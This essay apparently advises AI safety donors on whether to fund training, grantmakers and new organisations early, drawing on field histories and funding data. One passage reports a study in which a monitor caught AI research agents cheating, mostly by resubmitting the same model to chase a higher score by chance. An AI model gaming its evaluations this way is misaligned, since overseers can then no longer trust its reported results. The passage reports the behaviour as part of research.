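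Congress doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in America, from about $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then raised it little after that. By then universities had built laboratories and taken on trainees, who soon needed grants of their own. The share of applications that NIH funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen describe a career crisis among young researchers who had won their first grants during the boom and then couldn't count on renewing them.

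In 2022, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund offered the AI safety field large sums. People left their jobs relying on that money, which vanished within months when FTX collapsed. Anthropic is a very different business, but the value of its charitable commitments also depends on a volatile share price.

Goolsbee's result supports training people before the money comes, though the NIH's experience shows the risk of training many more than the field can employ afterwards. A donor can account for both by funding fewer trainees and setting aside money for their first year of work.

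### The people who decide on grants

Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, while its staff tripled. (The $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 also includes work outside that team.) The team still had only three grant investigators in late November 2025. Longview had six people working on AI grants.

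Hazell thinks each dollar did about as much good after the expansion as before. If so, the team had been short of staff, and good projects had been going without money. He was judging his own team's work, though, and most of those grants were too recent to have produced much. The budget and the staff also grew together, so the figures can't separate their effects. Still, the claim is believable, since Coefficient Giving had already said it spent too slowly in 2024, partly because it struggled to hire senior people.

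Both figures are out of date. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have roughly tripled since 2025. The worldwide number of grantmakers has presumably risen too, but nobody seems to have counted again. If the number is still between 30 and 60, each person now handles $17 million to $33 million of the field's roughly $1 billion a year. An extra $2 billion from the new donors would raise that to between $50 million and $100 million. Keeping each person's workload the same would take two new grantmakers for every existing one.

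Funders with too few grantmakers can cope by making larger grants. Redwood's $70 million didn't need a hundred times as much checking as a $700,000 grant. But these funders will favour large, established groups, and a two-person project with a good idea may never get a reply.

Somebody who knows the research can probably start assessing proposals within a few months. Finding out whether they are good at it takes longer, since a grant made in January 2027 might produce few results before 2028. An early donor could give ten candidates $50,000 each to distribute in small grants, and ask two experienced grantmakers to score the same applications independently. That would cost $500,000 plus salaries. By next summer the new donors would have some evidence about whose advice to trust. But the obvious candidates are working researchers, and each one who becomes a grantmaker stops doing research and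 mentoring.

### Will AI do the work first?

A beginner who starts in January 2027 would become a working researcher around mid-2028. That is also the latest date the AI Futures Project's November methods give for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. Someone who accepts those forecasts might reasonably question whether training human researchers is worthwhile.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best evidence that AI can already do part of this work. In the study, AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in language models, such as deceiving users or obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and posted the results for each other to build on. For all ten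 faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

The agents competed against 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to design a method, and they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the humans were paid $150.

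The contest favored the agents, because the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. A second experiment is more worrying for anyone who trains researchers. They gave the agents a human's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others, and the human ideas made no difference.

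The approach also extends beyond small models. In about 60 hours, a Claude model brought an early version of a slightly stronger Claude model to 65% on a broad behavioural audit. The released version, after all of Anthropic's usual alignment training, scored 72%.

But in all of this, humans had already decided what counted as a fault and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous faults to be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test, which would leave the agents with no measure to optimize. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, let agents search for methods, and then refine the best methods. Somebody also has to watch the agents for cheating. The monitoring system caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

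Another August study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested whether AI models can tell which of two safety research proposals is better, a skill that grantmakers need as much as researchers do. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt sure and saw a large gap in quality. Other researchers agreed with those verdicts an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

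Almost none of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested clearly beat guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test used 92 pairs, so a score can easily be 10 points off in either direction, and the ranking of the models means little. But being good at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at this kind of judgement.

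The 77% for humans also needs qualifying. Before they talked to each other, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A co-author confirmed in an online discussion of *TASTE* that agreement beat chance only after the conversations, and only when people felt strongly confident. The AI models didn't confer. Another participant in the online discussion calculated that the humans had spent around ten minutes on each proposal. Perhaps that was too short for anyone's experience to show, or perhaps experienced researchers are less good at picking proposals than the field assumes, in which case several years of training would help less than donors hope. Either way, a funder with two grantmakers should probably have them debate the big grants.

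Later studies disagree about where AI is weak:

- On taste in experiments, which *TasteVal* (2026) measures against human experts, AI now exceeds an expert baseline, according to analyses cited by Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*
- In their own test, in political science, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.
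- *IdeaTaste* (2026) found nearly the reverse. It compared over 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish, and the models picked up a field's topics but rarely arrived at its concrete approaches.

Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. *IdeaTaste* gives a proposal a higher score for resembling what humans later did, so a good approach that nobody had thought of would count against the model. The scoring can't explain all of the conflict, because expert reviewers gave their worst ratings to the ideas that appeared in no human paper.

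Outside these tests, AI still falls short in ordinary research jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

For now, the safest human skills seem to be noticing a danger that nobody has measured, building a test for it, and checking whether an AI agent's result is real. Choosing between proposals is probably safe too, subject to the doubts above. Running standard experiments to improve a known score looks much less safe. MATS's selection formula for its empirical track in summer 2026 gave 35% of the weight to technical execution, half of that for machine-learning engineering. That 35% may soon be too much, although someone who has never run an experiment will find it harder to catch an agent faking one.

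### What still pays in one, three or ten years

The value of early training depends on how much time the person has to do useful work once trained. Suppose an early donor would pay for the training in January 2027, a later donor would pay nine months later, and the trained person would do equally useful work every month until the decisive period. The share of that work lost by waiting for the later donor is then nine months divided by the number of months the person would have worked if trained early.

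| Training | Lead time | 1 year left | 3 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner to team leader | 5 years | Too late already | Too late already | 15% |
| Beginner to working researcher | 18 months | Too late already | 50% | 9% |
| Experienced person to grantmaker or safety engineer | 6 months | 100% | 30% | 8% |

With one year left, introductory courses and ordinary fellowships for beginners come too late. Paying skilled people to change jobs immediately could still help, especially people who can assess grants, build tests for dangerous behaviour or supervise AI agents. They would be useful for about six months, but only if they move before the new wealth arrives.

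Early money for fellowships matters most on a three-year timeline, where a nine-month delay halves the value of turning a beginner into a researcher. The objection about AI is also strongest on this timeline, because agents may take over much of the work just as the trainee is ready for it. A fellowship that has people build evaluations and investigate odd behaviour in models is more likely to prove worthwhile than one that mostly teaches them to run experiments, which could lose much of its value by 2028.

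If the decisive period is ten years away, nearly every kind of training is worthwhile, including doctorates and introductory courses. AI progress would probably also be slow in that case, so human researchers would matter for longer. But starting early is much less urgent. Waiting reduces the value of training by 8% to 15%, or a little more if trainees go on to mentor others, and the new donors will probably be willing to fund well-known fellowships.

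Coefficient Giving already has money available, so if an early donor gives MATS another $1 million, Coefficient Giving might give it $1 million less. Smaller, more unusual gifts are less likely to displace its funding. For example, a donor could pay three of the roughly 480 people who reached the last stage of MATS's summer 2026 selection without getting an offer. Paying them for a year, along with a senior researcher's time to supervise them, would probably cost less than $1 million, and the work could start in January.

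## Do new organisations need to be founded before large grants are available?

Trained people need somewhere to work, and some of the groups that could employ them in 2029 don't exist yet. A donor with $20 million to give in 2028 will seldom give it to a month-old group run by people they don't know. If earning a donor's trust takes two or three years, a $300,000 grant in early 2027 could determine whether a group is ready to receive large grants when the new wealth arrives. The histories of AI safety groups partly support this, but Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to a group about a month old.

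### What a large donor checks

Funders judge the applicant as well as the plan. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists typical questions about competence, references and how strongly former colleagues endorse the person. For a much larger sum, a careful donor will also want to see finished work, a manager who has run a team of the planned size, and accounts. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, posts its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 on its page *We are committed to transparency*. A US group that starts in January 2027 would normally file its first return in spring 2028, so a donor that summer could read one year of accounts. A group that starts in January 2028 would not normally file a return until 2029.

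Many foundations also avoid supplying most of a group's budget, because the group might collapse when the funding ends. If a donor won't supply more than half the budget, a group that raises $500,000 elsewhere can get at most $500,000 from that donor. Under US tax law, a charity that depends on one rich donor can also lose its status as a public charity. But a new charity has five years before the public support test applies, and money from a donor-advised fund (DAF) generally counts as public support.

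Coefficient Giving has applied this caution to Project Tailwind, the call for founders it opened in September, by offering grants in stages. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes grants of $200,000 to $2 million for the first 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million for another 18 to 36 months. To get more than $20 million, new groups need a "world-class founding team" and existing ones need a strong track record. A founder who used both periods in full would wait between 27 and 54 months for a grant of that size. Founders can move to the next stage early, though, and a group whose idea is going well may apply for the second grant after three months.

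### A year's head start, with made-up numbers

Suppose a new group can use $500,000 well in its first year and can at most double its budget each year after that. If it starts in January 2027, it can use up to $4 million in 2030, compared with $2 million if it starts a year later. The illustrative table also includes slower growth.

| Growth per year | Usable in 2030, if it starts in January 2027 | Usable in 2030, if it starts in January 2028 | Lost by waiting |
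|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.0 million | $2.0 million | 50% |
| 70% | $2.5 million | $1.4 million | 41% |
| 25% | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | 20% |

Waiting therefore costs most for the groups that would have grown fastest, and nobody can reliably pick those in advance.

A later donor may be able to make up for a year's delay by hiring fifteen people who already work together. That group might use $4 million in its first twelve months, in which case the 2027 start would give no advantage by 2030. But those fifteen people would be leaving another employer, and the field gains much less if that employer is also an AI safety group.

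When a late starter can't use $2 million in 2030, the donor will spend it on something else. That spending would do about a third as much good if the field's funding had tripled and returns were logarithmic, so the early start would be worth about $1.3 million of good work that year.

On a short timeline, waiting loses a larger share of the spending, but the sums are smaller. By the end of 2028 the early group has spent $1.5 million and the late one $500,000, so waiting loses two thirds of the spending. But neither group could have absorbed a $20 million grant by then. Somebody who expects the decisive period to come in 2028 should judge a new group by what it can do with its first million dollars, and should probably prefer to expand a group that already works.

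### How long four groups took

| Group | Started | Early support | Later large sum | Time from start | Recent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022 | A place inside another nonprofit | About $17 million, October 2024 | About 2 years | Over 30 staff |
| Apollo Research | May 2023 | $1.5 million, June 2023 | About $20 million of investment, 2026 (an estimate) | About 3 years | About 40 staff |
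| FAR.AI | 2022 | $625,000, December 2022 | Over $30 million from several funders, 2025 | About 3 years | Growing from 15 researchers to over 30 |
| MATS | By April 2022 | A grant in April 2022 | $11.8 million, July 2025 | Over 3 years | About 120 fellows per cohort |

METR had the shortest wait, helped by having started inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that already had a legal identity and a reputation. It became independent only in December 2023. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes the funding it received ten months later, part of about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. FAR.AI also operated under another charity's legal status for most of 2022, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship.

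Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive scheming, received its first large grant within about a month of launching. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records $1.5 million, and its *Apollo Research — General Support* records another $2.2 million later. Investors also put an estimated $20 million into Apollo's for-profit arm, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, but that money was not a grant.

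FAR.AI's funding rose the most steeply, from $625,000 to over $30 million. The first figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* (2022), and the second from *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which names five principal supporters. The $30 million is in commitments, so some of it may cover later years. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* dates the early grant to MATS, and MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the July 2025 donation.

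Staff grew more slowly than money. Apollo went from eight people to about forty in roughly three years (about 70% a year), and FAR.AI planned to double its number of researchers in one year. Doubling every year looks like an optimistic assumption for a group that has to hire.

At the pace of these four, a group that starts in January 2027 would get its first large sum between early 2029 and spring 2030. That is after every date for a superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures Project's November update, so founding groups to absorb later money makes sense mainly for donors with longer timelines. The pace may be faster now, because Coefficient Giving gives far more than it did in 2023. But the table leaves out groups that never got a large grant.

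### Small first grants, and how many groups survive

Manifund gives individual researchers and donors money to distribute. In August 2023, four of them gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a small research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, the new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving this summer. Manifund estimates that if the early grant had been a stake in a company, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole programme had cost.

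The calculation treats money raised as a measure of good done. It would also overstate the grant's effect if Timaeus's researchers would have joined Resolution anyway. Manifund chose the example for a fundraising post, but some of Manifund's other cases are persuasive because the grants were small. It paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's work on AI consciousness when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised over $2 million and assessed the welfare of a Claude model at Anthropic's request.

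Training programmes produce founders too. Kidd, writing for MATS, names Apollo and Timaeus among the groups its alumni started. Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety groups, introduced eleven new organisations from its winter 2024–25 programme in London. Those eleven are about two years old, too young for a survival rate to mean much.

The longest record comes from Ambitious Impact, called Charity Entrepreneurship until 2024. It chooses promising ideas, then trains founders and pairs them up. By its own count from a few years ago, about a fifth of its charities had closed or might close, and about two fifths had become as cost-effective as the best in their fields. Most of them work on global health or animal welfare, where founders can often copy a programme that already works. AI safety founders can rarely do this, so their failure rate is probably higher.

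A high failure rate is a weaker argument for waiting than it seems. Suppose a donor gives ten groups $500,000 each and eight of them close within two years. Starting all ten a year later wouldn't improve those odds, and donors would find out a year later which two deserve $5 million. The main drawback of funding them is that ten teams of three would occupy thirty capable people for a year or more.

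Keeping a young group open may be more urgent than founding another. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* describes how Apart, a research group, tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days and warned that it might have to close. The money would have covered eight staff and other costs for a year. At that rate, a similar group would need about $716,000 to operate from December 2026 to September 2027. If it closes in March, its staff will find other jobs, and a donor whose shares unlock in May can't easily bring the team back together.

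### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

Early grants don't always lead to later ones. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) campaigned in Washington for strict AI safety laws, including licences for AI development and independent audits. In two years its staff held over 400 meetings with congressional offices and got safety improvements into three draft bills. CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025.

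A former employee blamed both CAIP and its funders. CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. The employee also thought that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups, out of concern that bad advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or entrench a flawed law. Major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, which may have made them more comfortable paying for research. The employee roughly estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy.

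The employee at first put more of the blame on funders, but gave CAIP's own mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funding world. This change makes the account more credible, though it still comes from one side.

CAIP also had trouble proving that it worked. A research group can point to papers after a year, but CAIP was building relationships with congressional staff for a time when Congress might act. Its executive director estimated that the average staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Attention rose sharply in 2026, about a year after CAIP closed. A replacement starting this January would have to hire a team and meet congressional offices while the new Congress is choosing its bills.

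### Can a later donor simply commission a new group?

Resolution is the best evidence that new organisations can get large grants quickly. It researches *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and it started in June 2026. By 10 July, Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) had reported its $160 million grant. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, and Coefficient Giving was the only funder at the start. Coefficient Giving limited its risk by promising $108 million outright and making the other $52 million depend on hiring and computing needs.

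Resolution was a new organisation with experienced people. Geoffrey Irving leads it, and its researchers came from Timaeus and the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Jacob Tsimerman, whose institute got $10 million after 12 days, has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Founders like these can go straight to a large donor. A small early grant matters more to able people whom no large donor has heard of, and Timaeus in 2023 fits that description better than Resolution in 2026.

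Commissioning also takes a lot of staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient Giving, explains that finding people for missing projects needs far more staff per dollar than the team's other grantmaking. The team closed an open call for research proposals partly to free up staff time for this work. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* adds talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals, but doesn't expect to answer every submission.

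An early donor who backs a well-connected founder is probably paying for work that Coefficient Giving would have funded within months. The better prospects are founders who got no reply, or whose work Coefficient Giving avoids. Donors who can't find such people themselves could use Manifund or the new Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up with about $1 million to make fast, early grants, accepting that some will fail.

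New groups can also divide people who would do more together. Coefficient Giving considers talent the main constraint and suggests that some founders propose a new team inside an existing organisation instead. A host can immediately provide payroll, accounts and a reputation, as METR's did. A new group's effect on the field depends on where its staff come from. If five senior researchers quit Redwood to start one, they would slow down work that already has $70 million. Engineers who left an AI company's product team would add to the field, and after May some of them could pay for their own first year.

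AI agents weaken the growth example for some kinds of work. Resolution plans to automate much of its research, so it can spend money on computing as well as salaries. If five people with enough computing could use $4 million well in their first year, a donor in 2028 would lose little by waiting. Agents do less to speed up trust. Apollo tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and a company will want some experience with an outside group before giving it access to an unreleased model. An early start therefore matters more for groups that test AI companies' models or advise legislators than for groups whose research mostly needs computing.

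### Ransohoff's essay and a sceptical reply

The best-known argument that organisations should be built now is about philanthropy as a whole. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, counted about $370 billion of charitable money tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, at a time when investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion. If donors spent a tenth of it each year, they would need to place $37 billion, and she thought that annual figure could rise to about $100 billion. For comparison, $50 billion would fund 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. She argued that American charities could absorb that much in total, but that far too few would appeal to these donors, and the rest of the money would go unspent.

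Very few of the more than 1.5 million charities in the United States work on AI safety. Some readers objected that so many charities already exist, most of them tiny and short of money. This is a fair objection to founding more food banks, but a weaker one to founding AI safety organisations.

*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, published in August 2026 by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, questions both how much money will arrive and whether new organisations are needed to use it. It cites Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who estimates that the very rich give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce about $4.4 billion a year. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $220 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August alone. Existing groups could probably use that amount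 without new ones being founded.

But the 1.2% is a share of everything these people own, while most of Ransohoff's total is money already held by a foundation or pledged to charity. Ransohoff notes that foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. Her 10% is still a guess, and the OpenAI Foundation gave away a far smaller share in 2025.

Geneva Global also thinks most of the social sector has too many start-ups and pilot projects. It would rather see funders merge similar groups, give them shared business services and expand what has already worked. AI safety has less to expand, since even the established groups in the table are only about three to five years old. The advice on mergers and shared services fits better. Timaeus got access to far more money by joining Resolution, and a shared finance and hiring office for ten small groups would save each founder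 months of administration. An early donor could pay for such an office now, and it would still be useful if the new wealth turned out to be small.

Some groups will need other donors however much money AI-company employees give. METR doesn't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, so Anthropic's staff can't fund it, even through a donor-advised fund (DAF). It relies on foundations, government bodies and people in other industries. A new group that tests AI companies' models may want the same rule to protect its independence. Its replacement probability from Anthropic's current staff would then be zero in any year, and rivals that accept their money could offer researchers higher pay.

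## Can early money set the agenda that later donors follow?

Donors who sell Anthropic shares in 2027 will mostly choose from work that others have already funded. A new donor can put money into a problem within weeks if it has forty researchers, a standard test and a respected professor who can explain why it matters, but may never hear of a problem that two people work on in their spare time. So an early donor might influence much more money than they give.

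Later money can follow an early grant for different reasons, though fundraisers like to count all of it as the grant's success. The grant may have drawn in money that would otherwise have gone outside AI safety, or it may have steered money from one safety topic to another. Or the early donor may have gone first, and later donors would have funded the same topic anyway.

The earlier formula for the gain from funding now leaves out this influence. If an early gift moves L dollars of later money from work that does m units of good per dollar to work that does v, it adds L(v − m) to the gain. L is zero if the donor gives early but doesn't change where later money goes. Suppose a $100,000 gift, which itself does 1 unit of good per dollar, moves $2 million from work worth 0.3 units per dollar to work worth 0.4. This adds 200,000 units, twice what the gift does directly. If the gift has only a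 10% chance of moving that money, the expected addition is 20,000 units. If the favoured work turns out to be worth only 0.2, moving the money loses 200,000 units.

Even when a donation attracts matching funds, it may only change which group receives them. Many of the top groups funded by Coefficient Giving want less than half of their budget to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let them take about one more dollar from Good Ventures. The group gains two dollars, but the field probably gains only one, because Good Ventures would otherwise have given its dollar to a different safety group.

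### Who wrote the textbook

American medical ethics is an example of early money steering a subject. Until the 1960s, doctors were the accepted authorities on it. Then heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes how theologians and philosophers took over with donors' help. The Rockefeller Foundation gave much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, the first major institute for what became bioethics, and the Kennedy Foundation funded the second in 1971.

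In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Their instructors needed a textbook, and early staff of the Kennedy institute had written one, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Generations of students learned to reason from its principles, such as autonomy and justice, instead of the medical profession's own code.

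Muehlhauser estimates that the funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The scandals would probably have forced medical schools to teach some ethics eventually, so the funders only made that happen sooner. They seem to have had much more influence on whose ethics the schools taught.

The same grants might have failed in Europe. The historian Robert Baker argues that European medical societies kept control of medical ethics and left bioethicists with little authority, whereas the American profession had left a gap for them to fill. AI companies have left a smaller gap, at least in technical research, because they employ many of the researchers. An early donor probably has a better chance of setting the agenda on questions the companies neglect.

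### The Olin Foundation and the judges

People who want to show that donors can change a profession often cite the John M. Olin Foundation. It supported *law and economics*, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*, the foundation made its first grant on the subject in 1974, giving $100,000 to a centre at the University of Miami run by Henry Manne, a law professor. By the time the foundation closed in 2005, it had spent more than $68 million on the subject.

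But Olin wasn't the earliest donor. Scholars at the University of Chicago had started the field in the 1940s and 1950s, partly with money from another foundation, the Volker Fund. Olin was a later donor, drawn in by Manne, who introduced it to the field. Olin did then go on to influence law schools. In the 1980s it began paying for programmes at elite schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up.

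The effects of Manne's two-week economics course for federal judges are the best-measured part of this history. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studied judges who attended between 1976 and 1998. The centre paid for a beachside hotel, and almost half of all federal judges went. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

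This let Ash and colleagues compare how each judge's decisions changed after the course with changes among judges on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign most cases at random, so a change in a judge's rulings is unlikely to come from a change in the cases.

| After the course | Change | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal opinions | Up by about a third of a standard deviation, or half before 1987 | No clear effect in the long run |
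| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | In some versions, votes were already shifting before the course |
| Conservative votes in economics-related appeals | Up 30 points within six years, 5 points over all years | Small sample, and the 5 points could be chance |
| Prison sentences in criminal cases | Up 6 points | Clear only for the first two years |

Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could account for 10% of the rise in conservative judging between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply the 5-point effect by the 40% of appeal judges who attended, which gives 2 of the 20 points by which conservative voting rose. But the 5-point estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so the data are consistent both with no effect and with the course explaining more than a third of the rise.

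The effects on regulation and sentencing are still impressive for a two-week course, but Manne may not have needed Olin's money to run it. By his own account, he once wrote to eleven large corporations asking for $10,000 each and stressed the importance of antitrust law. All eleven paid, and the total was slightly more than Olin's first grant. An early donor who funds AI safety work that companies already like could be just as easy to replace.

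### How often donors start a field

Muehlhauser describes the growth of eight fields, and no donor clearly started any of them. Neoliberalism, the free-market movement associated with Friedrich Hayek, began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938. Geriatric medicine already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the John A. Hartford Foundation chose to focus on it in the early 1980s. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million, and Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without them. Environmentalism and animal advocacy relied mostly on members and small donors.

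Donor support didn't make every field grow either. Donors were the main source of support for cryonics, which freezes dead people in the hope of reviving them, and for molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build things atom by atom. Both fields stayed small for decades. The simplest explanation is that the ideas may not work. Muehlhauser also suspects that their advocates hurt themselves by seeking publicity before doing much science and by disparaging researchers in neighbouring fields.

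In Muehlhauser's eight cases, donors mostly enlarged an existing group of people and sped up its work. A donor in January 2027 should therefore probably look for a few researchers who already care about a neglected problem, instead of choosing a problem and hoping researchers appear. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often donors start new fields, and Muehlhauser picked them partly because they resembled AI safety in 2016 and had good written histories. He also spent less than ten hours on some of them.

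### What became of the 2015 grants

AI safety had its own early grants programme. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial, and many leading AI researchers signed it. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that their agreement persuaded Elon Musk to commit $10 million. Nearly 300 teams applied, and FLI chose 37 to share about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy.

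The topics had very different futures:

- **Learning what people want from their behaviour.** AI companies now use human preferences to train chatbots, mostly with methods that their own researchers developed. They had commercial reasons to do this, so the early donors may only have gone first.
- **Making AI explain its decisions.** The US defence research agency DARPA started a large programme on this soon afterwards. Open Philanthropy thought FLI's grants might have contributed but had no specific evidence.
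- **The theory of keeping a superintelligent AI's goals aligned with human values.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received a grant for this. Its mathematical approach never attracted many researchers, and it now mainly campaigns against building superintelligence.
- **AI policy.** The largest policy award, $1.5 million, went to a new research centre at Oxford, as listed in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The Oxford institute behind it closed in 2024, but AI policy has become a field with its own think tanks and training programmes.

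Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after 18 months. It thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the grants. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about academics relabelling their existing research as safety work. It had low confidence in these ratings, and one of the reviewers had helped run the programme. FLI's staff read the review before it was published.

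The clearest evidence of agenda-setting comes from the letter. Partly because of it, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, who then argued for similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. A letter costs almost nothing compared with $7 million in grants, but this one worked because respected researchers already agreed with it, and donors can't easily buy that kind of agreement.

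Dario Amodei sat on FLI's review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants. He now runs Anthropic and has pledged to give away most of his fortune, so after helping to choose the field's early topics, he may also choose its later ones.

### Will donors from Anthropic prefer comfortable research?

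Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for neoliberalism's success may be that its policies benefited large companies and their owners, who could afford to promote it. Critics expect something similar in AI safety, because much of the new wealth will belong to people who still hold shares in an AI company.

The critics' argument applies even if everyone is sincere. People who thought Anthropic was too dangerous mostly didn't join it, and those who did join have colleagues, friends and donation advisers with similar views. Thousands of individual donations could therefore favour tests and rules that companies accept, and research that improves their products. Groups hoping for grants might soften their criticism before any donor asks them to. They could also lose public trust if opponents portray them as a lobby for Anthropic's shareholders.

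Campaigners for a pause in AI development worry that technical research will crowd them out. In their view, funding research on this scale assumes that researchers can make superintelligent AI safe within a few years, given enough money. If that's wrong, the research could do harm by reassuring lawmakers while the companies race ahead. Well-paid research jobs would also attract people who might otherwise organise campaigns. Transformer reported in March that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, had accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

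Her accusation is evidence that the group didn't get funding, but the motive is conjecture. Moskovitz and Tuna have donated their own stake in Anthropic, though personal ties do exist. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has also argued for measures that make companies safer without slowing them down. This is one influential person's preference, and he may well be right.

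The political gifts of Anthropic's staff are better evidence of what they will pay for. By March they had given $401,250 to support four candidates, including Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener, who each wrote a binding law on AI companies. So some staff are willing to fund politicians who regulate their own employer. But Anthropic has also paid for campaigning for AI safeguards, so we can't tell from these gifts whether staff would fund a campaign that the company opposed. A breakdown of their charitable gifts would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

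### Replies to the critics

One reply is that Anthropic's staff disagree with each other. Coxon resigned from the company over the danger of extinction, and others who stayed may share his fears. Even a small minority of donors could greatly increase the budgets of campaign groups. If AI safety received an extra $2 billion a year and 1% of it went to groups that want a pause, they would get $20 million a year. Technical research might still grow much faster, but these groups would have far more money than they do now. Funding for technical research seems unlikely to take donations away from pause campaigns, since donors who prefer technical research probably wouldn't have funded a campaign anyway. The campaigns are more likely to lose staff to better-paid research jobs.

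Other large funders include Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and several governments. They are not entirely separate. The *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that its tables can count the same money twice when one funder gives through another, but says this probably doesn't change the overall picture much.

The research may also deserve the money. If safety methods that companies will adopt are the most useful thing to fund, a donor who funds them isn't biased just because Anthropic benefits. Donors may also turn down a pause campaign because they think governments won't agree to a pause. The disagreement is then about whether alignment research can succeed in time and whether a pause is politically possible, and knowing where a donor works doesn't answer either question.

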